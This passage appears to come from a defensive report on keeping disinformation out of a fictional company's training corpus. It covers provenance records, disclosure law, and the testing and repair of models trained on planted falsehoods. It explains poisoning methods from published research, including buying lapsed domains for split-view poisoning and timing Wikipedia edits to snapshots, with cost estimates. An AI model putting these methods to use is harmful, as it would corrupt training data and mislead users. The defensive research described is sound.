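Records of origin work best against content that misstates its source. Doppelganger's articles depend on readers believing that a well-known newspaper published them. If that newspaper signs everything it publishes, a crawler can detect that the fake has no valid signature. Signatures would help much less against the Pravda network, which publishes on its own domains and could sign every article without misstating its source.

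### How the records work

A snapshot is a saved copy of a page with the time of capture. It shows that the text existed by then, but not when it was first published, because a crawler may save a page years after publication.

A cryptographic hash is a short code that software computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters whatever the file's length. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. If Fernpost stores a page's hash when it captures the page, it can recompute the hash a year later to see whether its copy has changed. But anyone who can replace both the copy and the stored hash can hide the change.

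A digital signature solves that problem. The publisher has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key that anyone can use. Its software hashes the article and combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. A reader's software uses the public key to check that the signature matches the article. A certificate from a trusted authority links the public key to the publisher's name.

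Developers can also sign their own datasets. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency, the FBI and cybersecurity agencies in four countries, recommends signing the original version of a dataset and having each person who revises it sign the revision.

A transformation log records each step between the captured page and the training text, including the software version and the hashes before and after. In an append-only log, each entry also contains the hash of the previous entry, so changing an old entry breaks every link after it. The NSA recommends a signed log of this kind so that nobody can manipulate data unnoticed. Someone outside the team should keep a copy of the latest hash, because an administrator with all the keys could otherwise rebuild the whole chain.

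A dataset manifest lists the dataset's files and their hashes. The manifest has its own hash, so a single hash can identify the entire dataset.

### One document from capture to model

Here is a full record for one page in Fernpost's corpus. The newspaper and all the entries are invented, and the hashes are shortened.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Publisher | *Hafenblatt*, a local newspaper; domain registered to the same owner since 2009 |
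| Signature | None |
| Capture | 3 March 2026, 04:12, by Fernpost's crawler |
| Hash of the captured page | 7c1e… |
| Extraction | Extractor 3.2 removed menus and 14 comments; hash of the remaining text a95b… |
| Filtering | Filter 8 found no blocked domain, no duplicate and no match with known propaganda |
| Claim check | Nobody has checked the article |
| Source tag and weight | "Local newspaper", full weight |
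| Corpus | File 6,113 of 10,000 in corpus 12, which closed on 8 March; manifest hash e03d… |
| Use in training | Base model 5, once |
| Tools built on that model | Classifier 5.1 and assistant 5.1 |

The article wrongly reported that the government had cancelled the referendum. The newspaper corrected the page on 10 March, and Fernpost's crawler saved the new version on 15 March, a week after corpus 12 had closed. The record therefore shows that base model 5 was trained on the uncorrected article, and that both tools inherited whatever the model learned from it. Fernpost can put the corrected version in corpus 13.

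An auditor can also work backwards from the model. Base model 5's entry contains the manifest hash, which the auditor can recompute from the stored files. If an employee had quietly deleted the article after a complaint, file 6,113 would have a different hash and the check would fail. The NSA advises developers to do a similar check before every training run, and to stop and audit the database if it fails.

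The record can't show that this article caused the model to repeat the claim, because thousands of other pages may contain the same claim. Tracing a fault to particular documents requires testing the model itself.

For each label, Fernpost should also store the policy version, a code for the reviewer and the sources the reviewer consulted. If one of those sources turns out to be a propaganda site, the team can find every label that relied on it.

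### Pages that change after a dataset lists them

Some datasets contain only a list of web addresses, and each user downloads the content separately. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed that whoever buys a lapsed domain on the list can change what later users download. They called this split-view poisoning because the maintainer and the user see different versions of the same page.

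The team studied ten datasets that pair image addresses with captions or people's names. They estimated that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 41,000. To find out whether anyone still downloaded from those addresses, they bought six lapsed domains for each dataset and logged the requests, returning only error messages. They counted over 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

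Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that somebody had already done this, and found none. In one dataset, only one domain had changed both owner and images, and the new owner was a speculator showing advertisements.

Hashes expose this fault if the maintainer publishes one for each image and the user's software discards any download that doesn't match. After the researchers contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets added SHA-256 hashes. The researchers also added a checking option to the most popular download tool. But three large datasets that came out after the first version of the paper had no hashes. Even when hashes are published, download software may not check them. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but among the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

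Strict checking also discards a lot of harmless data. In 2023 the researchers returned to a set of 3.3 million images from 2018. About 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites often resize or re-encode their pictures, which changes the hash. Requiring a match would have discarded 62% of the surviving images. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design an image to fool them.

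Web pages probably change even more often than images, because their advertisements and lists of related headlines may differ at every visit. Hashing only the extracted article avoids most of these changes, but the hash would still change when a newspaper corrects a name. Fernpost could more simply store its own snapshot and hash that. NSA points out that crawled pages, unlike curated datasets, have no original checked version to compare against. The hash protects the page only from changes after capture, so it would also help preserve any false claims the page already contained.

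Common Crawl distributes saved copies, so every user gets the same text and split-view poisoning doesn't affect text already in the archive. Lapsed domains could still affect the next crawl, because a campaign might buy the domain of a closed local newspaper and inherit its place on any list of trusted sources. The *Hafenblatt* record therefore includes the domain's registration, and a change of owner should prompt Fernpost to review the site again.

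### Edits timed to Wikipedia's snapshots

Wikipedia's volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site. An edit that is online for only ten minutes can stay in a snapshot permanently if the page is copied during that time. Carlini and colleagues found that pages were copied in a predictable order and on a predictable timetable. They estimated that an attacker could have got edits into the snapshot copies of 6.5% of English articles. Zhang and colleagues used this figure to argue that large-scale poisoning was practical.

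The researchers made no edits themselves and worked only from past snapshots and edit histories. Wikipedia would probably block an account that tried to edit so many pages. The estimate is more worrying if an attacker targets only a few articles, because they could try again at each snapshot. Of the 35 other languages the team analysed, 22 were easier to poison than English, and the highest estimate was 25.3%.

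A hash doesn't help here, because the snapshot contains exactly what Wikipedia copied. The researchers proposed two changes that would require a false edit to survive longer to get into the released snapshot. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order over a day, so nobody could predict when it would copy a given page. Based on an average of 2.5 hours to remove vandalism, they estimated that this would protect about 90% of articles. Or Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. In the English edit history, editors reversed about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would cut the number that got through to a fifth.

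Those percentages cover only edits that somebody eventually reversed. A plausible false date that no editor ever noticed isn't counted, and it would get through however long the delay. Articles with few readers and languages with few editors would benefit least from a delay, and they are also where there are the fewest other pages to counter a false one.

Wikipedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out, but in May 2025 the NSA still described the snapshots as happening at known times and recommended the same two changes. Fernpost doesn't have to wait for Wikipedia to make them. It can use a month-old snapshot and check the public edit history to remove anything that editors have since reversed.

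### What the current schemes record

Several organisations have published formats or guidance for provenance records, and these differ in what they cover. None of the four formats requires anyone to check whether the content is true. The NSA does recommend fact-checking training data, but says it is not yet practical to prescribe precise methods for removing inaccurate text at web scale.

| Scheme | What it applies to | What it records or recommends | Main weakness against disinformation |
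|---|---|---|---|
| Data & Trust Alliance standards | A whole dataset | Source, history, rights, dates and intended use | One dataset can contain millions of publishers |
| Croissant | A dataset, a file, a column or a single value | Files, hashes, processing steps, people and software involved | Hashes and origin details are optional |
| SPDX dataset profile | A dataset | Preparation, characteristics, access and licences | Only the licence statements are compulsory |
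| C2PA content credentials | One image, video or article | Signer, edits and time | Rewording the text leaves the credentials behind |
| NSA guidance | A developer's whole process | Hashes, signatures, logs, fact-checking and certification | Advice only, with no standard file format |

The Data & Trust Alliance is a consortium of large companies. Its standards cover eight areas, which also include privacy, the type of data and restrictions on use (Bobbit, *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*). OASIS, a standards organisation, is developing them further with support from Cisco, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat (OASIS, 2025). Its committee approved a draft in May 2026, and OASIS invited public comments until 12 June (*Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01*, 2026).

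The standards suit companies that buy datasets from suppliers. Fernpost could use them for its 50,000 question-and-answer pairs from contractors. For the crawled corpus, listing the source as "public web pages" would be correct but almost useless.

The *Croissant Format Specification* (2026), from the industry consortium MLCommons, offers the most detail. It gives sample records for a file from a web crawl, for labels produced by software, and for labels from individual human annotators, each identified by a code. It advises against hashing a file that is still changing, because the hash would soon be wrong. If Fernpost kept the year's user reports in one growing file, it would have no hash to reveal unwanted changes until January. Fernpost could avoid this by closing a file each night and hashing it then.

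Croissant also has the widest reported use. MLCommons (2026) counts 700,000 datasets with Croissant metadata, and says that three large dataset repositories, Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML, build it in and that Common Crawl has adopted the new version, 1.1. But the total doesn't show how many datasets have a traceable history. It includes records in earlier versions, which lack the machine-readable provenance introduced in 1.1, and a repository can generate a record automatically from whatever description the uploader wrote.

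SPDX began as a way to list the components and licences of software. Its dataset profile can describe how someone prepared a dataset, but SPDX's *Dataset* page requires only two statements: the licence the supplier declared and the licence that applies according to the person describing the dataset. A propaganda archive with clear licence terms would meet both requirements. The profile is also part of a draft international standard from ISO, which may spread its use without making it stricter about origin.

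C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, deals with individual items instead of datasets. Its content credentials are signed statements about an item, such as who made it and how they edited it. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials*, decisions about trust are based on the signer's identity. In the opening example, the propaganda outlet's article would pass every technical check, and Fernpost would still have to decide whether to trust the outlet. The NSA recommends content credentials but warns that they don't by themselves show whether something is true.

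### Attaching credentials to text

Unlike a photograph file, plain text has no room for hidden data, so C2PA offers a method that turns the credentials into invisible characters and places them in the text, where they can survive copying and pasting. Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, object that this breaks the rules of Unicode, the standard that gives every character its code. The characters are valid, but Unicode reserves them for choosing between versions of a visible character. According to the documentation for one software tool, *Crate c2pa_unstructured_text*, C2PA recommends the method only when no other is feasible.

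Web pages can carry credentials in script or link elements in their code under version 2.4 of the specification, according to another tool's description, *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. Extraction software normally removes those elements, and later cleaning may well delete invisible characters too. Fernpost should therefore check the credentials on the captured page before extracting the text, and store the result in its own record.

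### Missing and wrong records

A standard format doesn't make an entry accurate. IBM's *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024) describes a trial of the Alliance's standards and notes that public provenance information can be wrong or missing, in which case staff have to track down the details by hand. IBM reports that the standards shortened its reviews, but this is weak evidence of how much they help, because IBM gives no figures, changed other tools and processes at the same time, and helped write the standards.

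The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace the origins of AI training data, audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023. It found that licence information on popular hosting sites was missing more than 70% of the time, with error rates above 50%. Licences are fairly easy to verify because the original authors usually state them. Entries about who first wrote a news story are harder to check, so there is little reason to expect them to be more reliable.

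Even the opening example in the Croissant specification gives 32-character codes for two files in the field for SHA-256 hashes, which have 64 characters. An MD5 hash, an older kind, has 32. Software that checked those files against the example would reject them even if nobody had changed them.

The NSA suggests that developers consider requiring suppliers to formally certify that their datasets and models contain no known compromised data. This would give suppliers a reason to check for such data. But the word "known" limits the certification to disinformation that somebody has already found, so a supplier who had never checked could sign it honestly.

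### When the text moves to another site

Propaganda often reaches readers through sites that have no visible link to its author. Most of the Chinese state-coordinated text that Waight and colleagues found was outside known government and news domains, so even a perfect record of each page's publisher would usually not have shown the state's involvement.

Each kind of record fails differently when text is copied. If a blog copies the propaganda outlet's article word for word, the hash of the extracted text may still match the original. Changing one word changes the hash, but a search for matching word sequences would still find the copy. Neither method finds a paraphrase or translation. Credentials embedded as invisible characters can survive a simple paste, but someone who wants to hide the origin can delete them or retype the text.

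In the Fernpost example, the outlet publishes its false article on 1 March. Three blogs paraphrase it the next day, and a *Hafenblatt* reporter, working from one of the blogs, writes the story that Fernpost captures on 3 March. Every entry in the *Hafenblatt* record is accurate, including the newspaper, the capture time and the processing steps, but none links the story to the outlet. Croissant has a field for recording that one item derives from another, but someone has to know about the connection to fill it in. Capture times are only a hint, because they show which version the crawler found first, not who copied from whom.

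The NSA suggests that developers using crawled data rely on consensus, for instance by trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites. This may work for pictures of ordinary objects, but it is poor advice for news, because the rule counts copies of a story as agreement, as does a fact-checker that counts pages. In the invented regional vote, the rule would keep the planted story and discard the voter's post about the closed polling station. It might also discard a true report that only one newspaper had.

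Counting independent origins would be better than counting sites. Fernpost could group pages with matching text and count each group as one source, which would deal with straightforward copies. It could also follow links and credits such as "according to the ministry", though people trying to hide where a story came from have a reason to leave those out. For the most sensitive topics, a reviewer may have to phone the newspaper and ask where it got the story.

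### Cost and small publishers

The basic records take little storage. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes in binary form, so hashes for Fernpost's billion pages would fill about 32 gigabytes. At one kilobyte each, the full records would fill a terabyte. The captured pages would need more space, 25 terabytes if each compressed page took 25 kilobytes. At an assumed $20 per terabyte a month, storing them would cost about $500 a month, which is very little compared with the cost of training a model.

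Staff time is the larger expense. If checking who runs a website takes five minutes, one person would need about five months to check the 10,000 largest sites in the corpus. Smaller sites would go unchecked, although they may supply most of the text about a local event. The NSA advises organisations that can't afford the necessary checks to avoid web-crawled data until better ways of establishing trust exist. Few companies that train language models are likely to follow that advice, since it would remove most of their training text.

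Signing also burdens publishers. A local newspaper would need suitable software, a certificate and someone to manage its keys, all of which a state broadcaster can easily afford. If Fernpost gave signed pages more weight, it could favour state-coordinated media over the small newsrooms and witnesses who contradict them. Some witnesses also have good reason not to attach their names to what they saw.

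Fernpost should therefore treat a valid signature as evidence of who published a page, but should not penalize pages without one unless they claim to come from a newspaper known to sign everything. Fernpost can also help small publishers by hashing each page at capture and having an outside service time-stamp the hash. C2PA describes such time-stamps as proof that an item existed at a given moment. The voter's post would then have a dated copy that nobody could alter unnoticed, even if she later had to delete the original.

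## What the law requires developers to document and disclose

Fernpost would keep most of its provenance records by choice. The laws that apply to its training data mostly require general descriptions, largely so that copyright holders and people whose personal data a developer used can enforce their rights. None of them requires Fernpost to search its corpus for disinformation. The main rules, as of 5 December 2026, are these:

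| Rule | Who it binds | What they must show | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53, public summary | Providers of general-purpose AI models in the EU, including open-source ones | Main datasets and the largest websites crawled | The Commission's AI Office | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 53, technical documentation | The same providers, except most open-source ones | Where data came from, how they cleaned it, how they detect unsuitable sources | The AI Office, in confidence | The same |
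| EU AI Act, Article 10 (not yet in application) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Origin, labelling, cleaning and gaps of each dataset | The AI Office or national authorities | The same |
| EU Digital Services Act | Online platforms, with extra duties for the largest | Error rates of automated moderation; for the largest, risk assessments and audits | The Commission or national regulators | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
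| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | A general summary of the datasets | No designated regulator | None stated |

### The EU's public summary

As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, images or video. A common estimate of the number of operations is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. If trained on a trillion tokens, Fernpost's model would exceed that threshold at about 17 billion parameters. Fernpost doesn't sell the model, but offering users an assistant built on it also counts as putting the model on the market.

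The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what such a provider must publish. The summary covers every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning, but in little detail. The provider reports the amount of text by choosing one of only three ranges, and the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. It must name any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data it used of a given type, such as text. If it crawled the web itself, it must also list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

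In the template, providers also describe how they remove illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and terrorist content. False political claims are usually legal, so a provider could complete this part fully without having any filter for them. The compulsory sections do not cover documents that a system retrieves while answering, unless the model learns from them. The summary would therefore contain no sign of the false claim that Fernpost's assistant picked up from search results. In *Safeguarding Access to Reliable Information in the Age of AI*, Şimşek (2026) wants lawmakers to clarify the distinction between training on content and retrieving it.

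The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Office can demand corrections and impose fines, but it does not check whether particular works are in the training data.

### Whether the summary would reveal propaganda

Fernpost's hypothetical corpus contains a billion pages, including 20,000 from known propaganda sites. Suppose the corpus comes from 10 million domains, and the propaganda pages come from 100 sites with 200 pages each.

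If Fernpost took the pages from Common Crawl, it only has to name and link to Common Crawl, because the domain list covers only a provider's own crawling. If it used its own crawler and is a small or medium-sized company, it must list 1,000 domains, and a site with 200 pages would almost certainly not be among them. A larger company would have to list a million domains. The average domain in this corpus has 100 pages, and most have far fewer, so many of the propaganda sites might well appear. Anyone with CheckFirst's list of Pravda domains could then find that network's sites in minutes.

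The "top 10%" in the EU's data-disclosure requirement may mean a tenth of all domains, ranked by size, or the domains that together supply a tenth of the content. Under the second reading, a few giant sites could fill the list. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reports uncertainty about the requirement's scope.

Even the longest list of domains would miss most of the disinformation. Word matching found another 280,000 suspect pages in Fernpost's corpus, mostly copies on sites not associated with propaganda. A comment planted on a newspaper's website would appear only as the newspaper's domain. In the summary, the provider must describe datasets that it paid people to label and name the services from which it took user data, but it doesn't have to report how many labels came from user reports or how many were wrong.

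### What developers have published

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin collects and grades the summaries. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only four, none from the largest developers. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80, along with 46 models that the lab thinks should have a summary but don't. Most of the growth came around or after the start of enforcement, which suggests that the threat of fines matters. In late August, the AI Office sent formal information requests to more than 30 companies without summaries, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

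One of the four early summaries describes Bielik v3 11B Instruct, a model from the Polish open project SpeakLeash. It identifies Bielik as a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model, with fine-tuning data that came from Polish and EU legal and administrative sources and included Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. Naming those Wikipedia editions would help an auditor, because false edits may last longer in editions with few editors. But the summary refers readers to separate papers for the list of public datasets. Under the Commission's rules, a company that modifies someone else's model need only describe the data it added, so Bielik's summary would not cover a falsehood inherited from Mistral's training data.

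Microsoft's data summary for Phi-4 is much less informative. To the question of whether public data was used in training, Microsoft answers that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Blankvoort and colleagues gave the summary a D for transparency and an F for usefulness. Those grades are a little harsh as a judgment of compliance, because Phi-4 came out before August 2025 and doesn't need the summary the law requires until 2027, and Microsoft didn't present this document as that summary.

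The grades are based on 242 checks of how well a provider filled in the template. Some checks cover optional fields, so a C doesn't prove that the provider broke the law. A high grade also doesn't mean that outsiders could trace the sources. Bria 3.2, an image model trained only on licensed data, earned an A for usefulness although the template requires very little detail about licensed data.

The omissions matter more to someone looking for propaganda. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AI Accountability Lab, 2026) reports that no provider had named the websites it crawled. Most providers that used Common Crawl didn't say which version. The version matters because the archive held far more Pravda articles in late 2025 than a year earlier.

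### What regulators can see in confidence

Article 53 also requires providers to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. The documentation must cover where the data came from, how the provider selected and cleaned it, and any measures to detect unsuitable sources. Fernpost's blocklists and propaganda searches would belong here. But the Act doesn't say that disinformation makes a source unsuitable, so a provider that never looked for disinformation could leave the subject out of its documentation.

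The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI has three chapters. The transparency chapter includes a standard form for this documentation, the copyright chapter covers lawful crawling, and the safety and security chapter applies only to the most powerful models. Companies that don't sign the code, or that sign only part of it, as xAI did with the safety and security chapter, still have to meet the law's requirements.

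### Whether a moderation classifier is high-risk

Article 10 is stricter about the data itself. Datasets for high-risk AI systems must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, and providers must record where the data came from and how people labelled it. Article 15 adds measures against data poisoning. Together, the two articles would cover much of what Fernpost needs to do about false reports and manipulated ratings.

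The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems almost certainly won't apply to a moderation classifier. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, including hiring, education, law enforcement and systems intended to influence how people vote. Content moderation is not among them. A poisoned classifier could affect a referendum by letting false claims through, but its intended purpose is to flag them. The European Parliament proposed in 2023 to add the recommender systems of very large social media platforms, but the final law left them out. A small doubt remains because the Commission's guidelines on what counts as high-risk were still a draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

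The high-risk rules, originally due in August 2026, have also been delayed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, mainly because technical standards were late. It also gave providers of older generative systems until 2 December 2026 to mark their output as AI-generated in a form that software can read. This may help developers only a little in keeping unmarked machine-written text out of a corpus, since people running disinformation campaigns have good reason to remove the marks.

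### What the Digital Services Act adds

The Digital Services Act applies to moderation tools whatever their risk class. Except for the smallest companies, platforms must report regularly on their automated moderation, including its accuracy and possible rate of error. But a low error rate can hide poor precision, as Fernpost's 1.5% error rate does.

Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess each year how their service could harm elections and public debate, taking account of their moderation systems and of deliberate manipulation. They must then reduce the risks they find and pay for an independent audit. A competent auditor would ask about organised false reporting and might well want to see the labels. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 makes these assessments the starting point for examining AI built into such platforms, and puts the AI Office in charge of enforcing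 the AI Act there. Outsiders would have to examine Fernpost's classifier this closely only if the company reached that size, and even then it would not have to publish the training data.

### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 to generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 and offered to Californians, whether free or paid. The developer must post a high-level summary of its training datasets on its website. The summary must include their sources or owners, the number of data points (a range is enough), when the developer collected the data, and whether the datasets contain copyrighted or personal material. It must also state whether the developer cleaned the data and why. Systems used only for security, for operating aircraft or for national defence are exempt.

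The developer of Fernpost's assistant could probably comply with AB 2013 by saying that it collected about a billion public web pages over certain years and removed duplicates and spam. The law doesn't clearly require a list of websites. It doesn't cover the classifier, because the classifier produces verdicts rather than new content, but it does cover the base model that the classifier shares with the assistant. AB 2013 doesn't specify a penalty or an enforcement agency. Public prosecutors could probably enforce it through California's general law against unfair competition, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

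### The dispute over fuller disclosure

The best argument for requiring more disclosure is that it would help outsiders audit commercial corpora, most of which researchers can't search directly. If a developer published its full list of domains and crawl dates, outsiders could count the known propaganda sites and look up the captured pages. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes the Commission for replacing the proposed exact figures for size and composition with broad ranges.

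Developers object that their choice of data is a trade secret. Reuters' *Analysis-EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) described it as one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets. The Commission partly accepted this objection and does not require developers to disclose the exact mix of sources. At the end of 2025, xAI sued California over AB 2013, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets and compels it to speak. The mix and the filtering rules plausibly have commercial value, since developers spend heavily on finding combinations that work. A competitor would probably gain little from learning which month of Common Crawl a company downloaded.

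Fuller lists would also expose developers to copyright claims. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and the AI Accountability Lab found nothing about scraped domains in Anthropic's summary. The risk of such claims gives companies a strong incentive to write vaguely, but it is a weak reason for the law to let them omit details, because one of the summary's stated purposes is to help rights holders.

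The risk of helping attackers deserves more weight here. Most pages fail a developer's filters, so a list of domains that had passed would let a disinformation campaign focus on sites more likely to get into the training data. The Commission also encourages providers to tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped a particular domain. A propaganda network that owns the rights to its articles could use this to check whether it had succeeded in planting them. But a list published after training could only help attackers influence later models, and Common Crawl's public index already shows which sites it visits.

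More disclosure doesn't automatically lead to better data. A list of a million domains, for example, is useful only if someone has the time and skill to search it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) compares disclosure rules to nutrition labels and argues that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work.

A sensible compromise would be to disclose more to auditors than to the public. Fernpost could publish its crawl dates, the share of its corpus from known propaganda sites and the results of its sampled claim checks, none of which would help an attacker much. Independent auditors could inspect the full domain list, the filter settings and the labels under a duty of confidentiality. The Digital Services Act sets a precedent by giving approved researchers access to some data from very large platforms, but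 no current rule gives them the same right to a developer's training corpus.

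## Testing a new model and repairing one that has learned falsehoods

Fernpost retrains its classifier regularly, and each retraining can introduce falsehoods through new labels or a new base model. The team can't learn from a law or provenance record whether this has happened, so it has to test the new classifier's behavior before releasing it. It also needs a way to repair a model already in use.

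### Comparing a new classifier with the old one

Bursztein suggests several ways to compare a retrained classifier with its predecessor. In a silent launch, both classify the same live posts, but only the old one's decisions take effect. In an A/B test, the new one handles a small fraction of the traffic. In backtesting, it classifies old posts.

Suppose Fernpost's two classifiers disagree on 3,000 of a day's 200,000 posts. The team sorts the disagreements by topic and language, and reviewers read a sample from each group. Counting flags isn't enough, because the new classifier could flag as many posts as the old one but flag different ones.

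A silent launch shows only where the new classifier disagrees with the old one, so it won't reveal a false story that both miss. Bursztein therefore also recommends a "golden dataset", a test set of checked examples that a classifier must judge accurately before release. It should contain both known attacks and normal content. For Fernpost, the normal content should include fact-checks that quote a falsehood and accurate reports that organised users have tried to get removed. Without those, a classifier that flagged every post about the referendum would pass the test.

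Trained reviewers should label the test set, because labels from user reports could contain the same errors as the training data. The team also has to search the training data for copies of the test posts, since a classifier can memorise a post's label. The team should add new stories to the test set as they appear but keep the old examples, so that it can still compare versions of the model.

### Testing each story in each language

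Suppose Fernpost has raised its recall to 90%, and one false story accounts for 1% of false posts. A new classifier catches only 30% of the posts about that story and does as well as before on the rest. Its total recall is

0.99 × 90% + 0.01 × 30% = 89.4%

In a test with 1,000 false posts, that means six more misses. Nobody would notice them, because choosing a different 1,000 posts could easily move overall recall by almost two percentage points. In general, overall recall changes by a story's share of the false posts multiplied by the change in recall for that story. The same formula applies to a language.

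A separate test of 50 posts about the story would show the damage at once, because the number caught would fall from about 45 to 15. But 50 posts can't reliably distinguish a catch rate of 90% from one of 85%. Testing 40 stories in 12 languages would also take 24,000 posts, or about a year and a half of labelling at 300 posts a week. If each of the 480 tests had a 5% chance of a false alarm, each release would produce about 24 false alarms. Fernpost should start with the most harmful stories in the languages where they circulate, and repeat any failed test with new posts before it blocks a release.

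General benchmarks are even less likely to reveal the problem. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on text that put the spleen on the wrong side of the body. The model preferred the false location in all 12 targeted tests, but still correctly answered both questions about the spleen's location on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. Only six of MMLU's 14,042 questions mention the spleen. The model's overall MMLU score fell from 77.4% to 69.3% after the extra training, but a control trained on the same kind of text with the correct location scored 69.6%. Someone who compared only the scores before and after training would have blamed the false text for a drop that mostly occurred with true text too.

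### Correct answers and wrong decisions

A team might also test a model by asking it directly about each false claim, but Tian and Rizoiu's main experiment, from October 2026, gives good reason to use other tests as well. They trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 for each country they targeted. For each model, they also trained a control on matching text that named the true capitals.

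They then had the models play a guessing game that was not in the training data. A board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. The model isn't shown the board. It answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the capital is one of four named cities. A fixed program picks the city that best fits the answers. Any two cities differ on four of the seven questions, so the program can correct for one wrong answer.

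When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of tests. In the game, they led the program to the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the controls did. This is partly because the program usually reaches the false capital only if at least three of the four questions that separate it from the true one are answered in its favor.

The false training also caused errors beyond those choices. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy in the game was 61.7%, against 88.1% for its control, but choices of the false capital account for only 10.3 points of the difference. Answers that partly fit the true capital and partly fit the false one can lead the program to choose a third city. A test that counted only choices of the false capital would miss most of the added errors.

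The direct test could also miss damage altogether. With 500 false statements per country, the two smallest models each still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. In the smaller model, those 15 cases produced 26 of the 63 rounds in which the choice moved from the true capital to the false one, and in the larger they produced 12 of 18. Between two models trained only on true text, such changes happened in about three rounds at the smaller size and one or two at the larger.

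The doses were very high. At 1,000 per country, false statements made up about a third of the smaller models' training text. The researchers' second case is closer to real disinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had in fact taken legal action of some kind against 183 people and charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires.

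Tian and Rizoiu trained a small model on text that included passages from the posts, which made up 1.76% of the total. They trained other copies on corrected versions of the passages or on neutral text, with three runs of each version. They made the same 12 requests for summaries, opinions and briefings in each run, which gave 36 answers per version. Fifteen answers stated that there had been arson arrests after training on the false posts, compared with three after corrected training and one after neutral training. The exact rate is uncertain because the three runs with the false posts varied a lot (five, two and eight answers out of 12) and the study covers only one story.

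Seven of the 15 answers said that police had arrested 183 people. Others gave the number as 13, 18 or 133, so an auditor who searched for "183" would have missed more than half of the false answers. The researchers varied the number and the wording separately. When the training text said "arrests for arson" but gave the correct number, 24, the model still told the arrest story in 58% of its answers. It never told that story when the text said 183 but described the charges correctly.

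Fernpost should therefore test its assistant with ordinary tasks as well as direct questions. In the bushfire case, requests for a public briefing produced the false claim most often, in seven of nine answers. The classifier's test set should include posts that tell the same story with a different number or no number. Tian and Rizoiu didn't test classifiers, but a classifier also has to apply what its base model learned without being given a direct question about it.

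### More training on true text

Continuing to train on clean text may not repair a model that has learned a falsehood. When Tian and Rizoiu tried this with text that left out the affected countries, false answers rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

Training on the correct capitals restored the direct answers but could make the decisions much worse. In one study, the false statements had replaced all the true ones about 11 countries. After the correction, the models preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of tests, but their accuracy in the game fell from above 80% to 10.8%, below the 12.5% expected from random guessing. Control models that had never learned the falsehoods scored 88.4% after the same extra training. The corrected models rarely chose the false capital, but their yes-or-no answers had become almost random.

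Disinformation on the web more often appears alongside true pages than replaces them. When the researchers added false statements without removing the true ones, the correction worked better. The models preferred the right capital in 98.8% of tests, and their accuracy in the game fell only from 88.8% to 82.7%, with no consistent difference from the controls. All these results come from a 1.5-billion-parameter model with three runs per study, so a large assistant might respond differently. But they show that the team has to repeat the whole release test after a correction, including the tasks that depend on the corrected fact.

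### Unlearning

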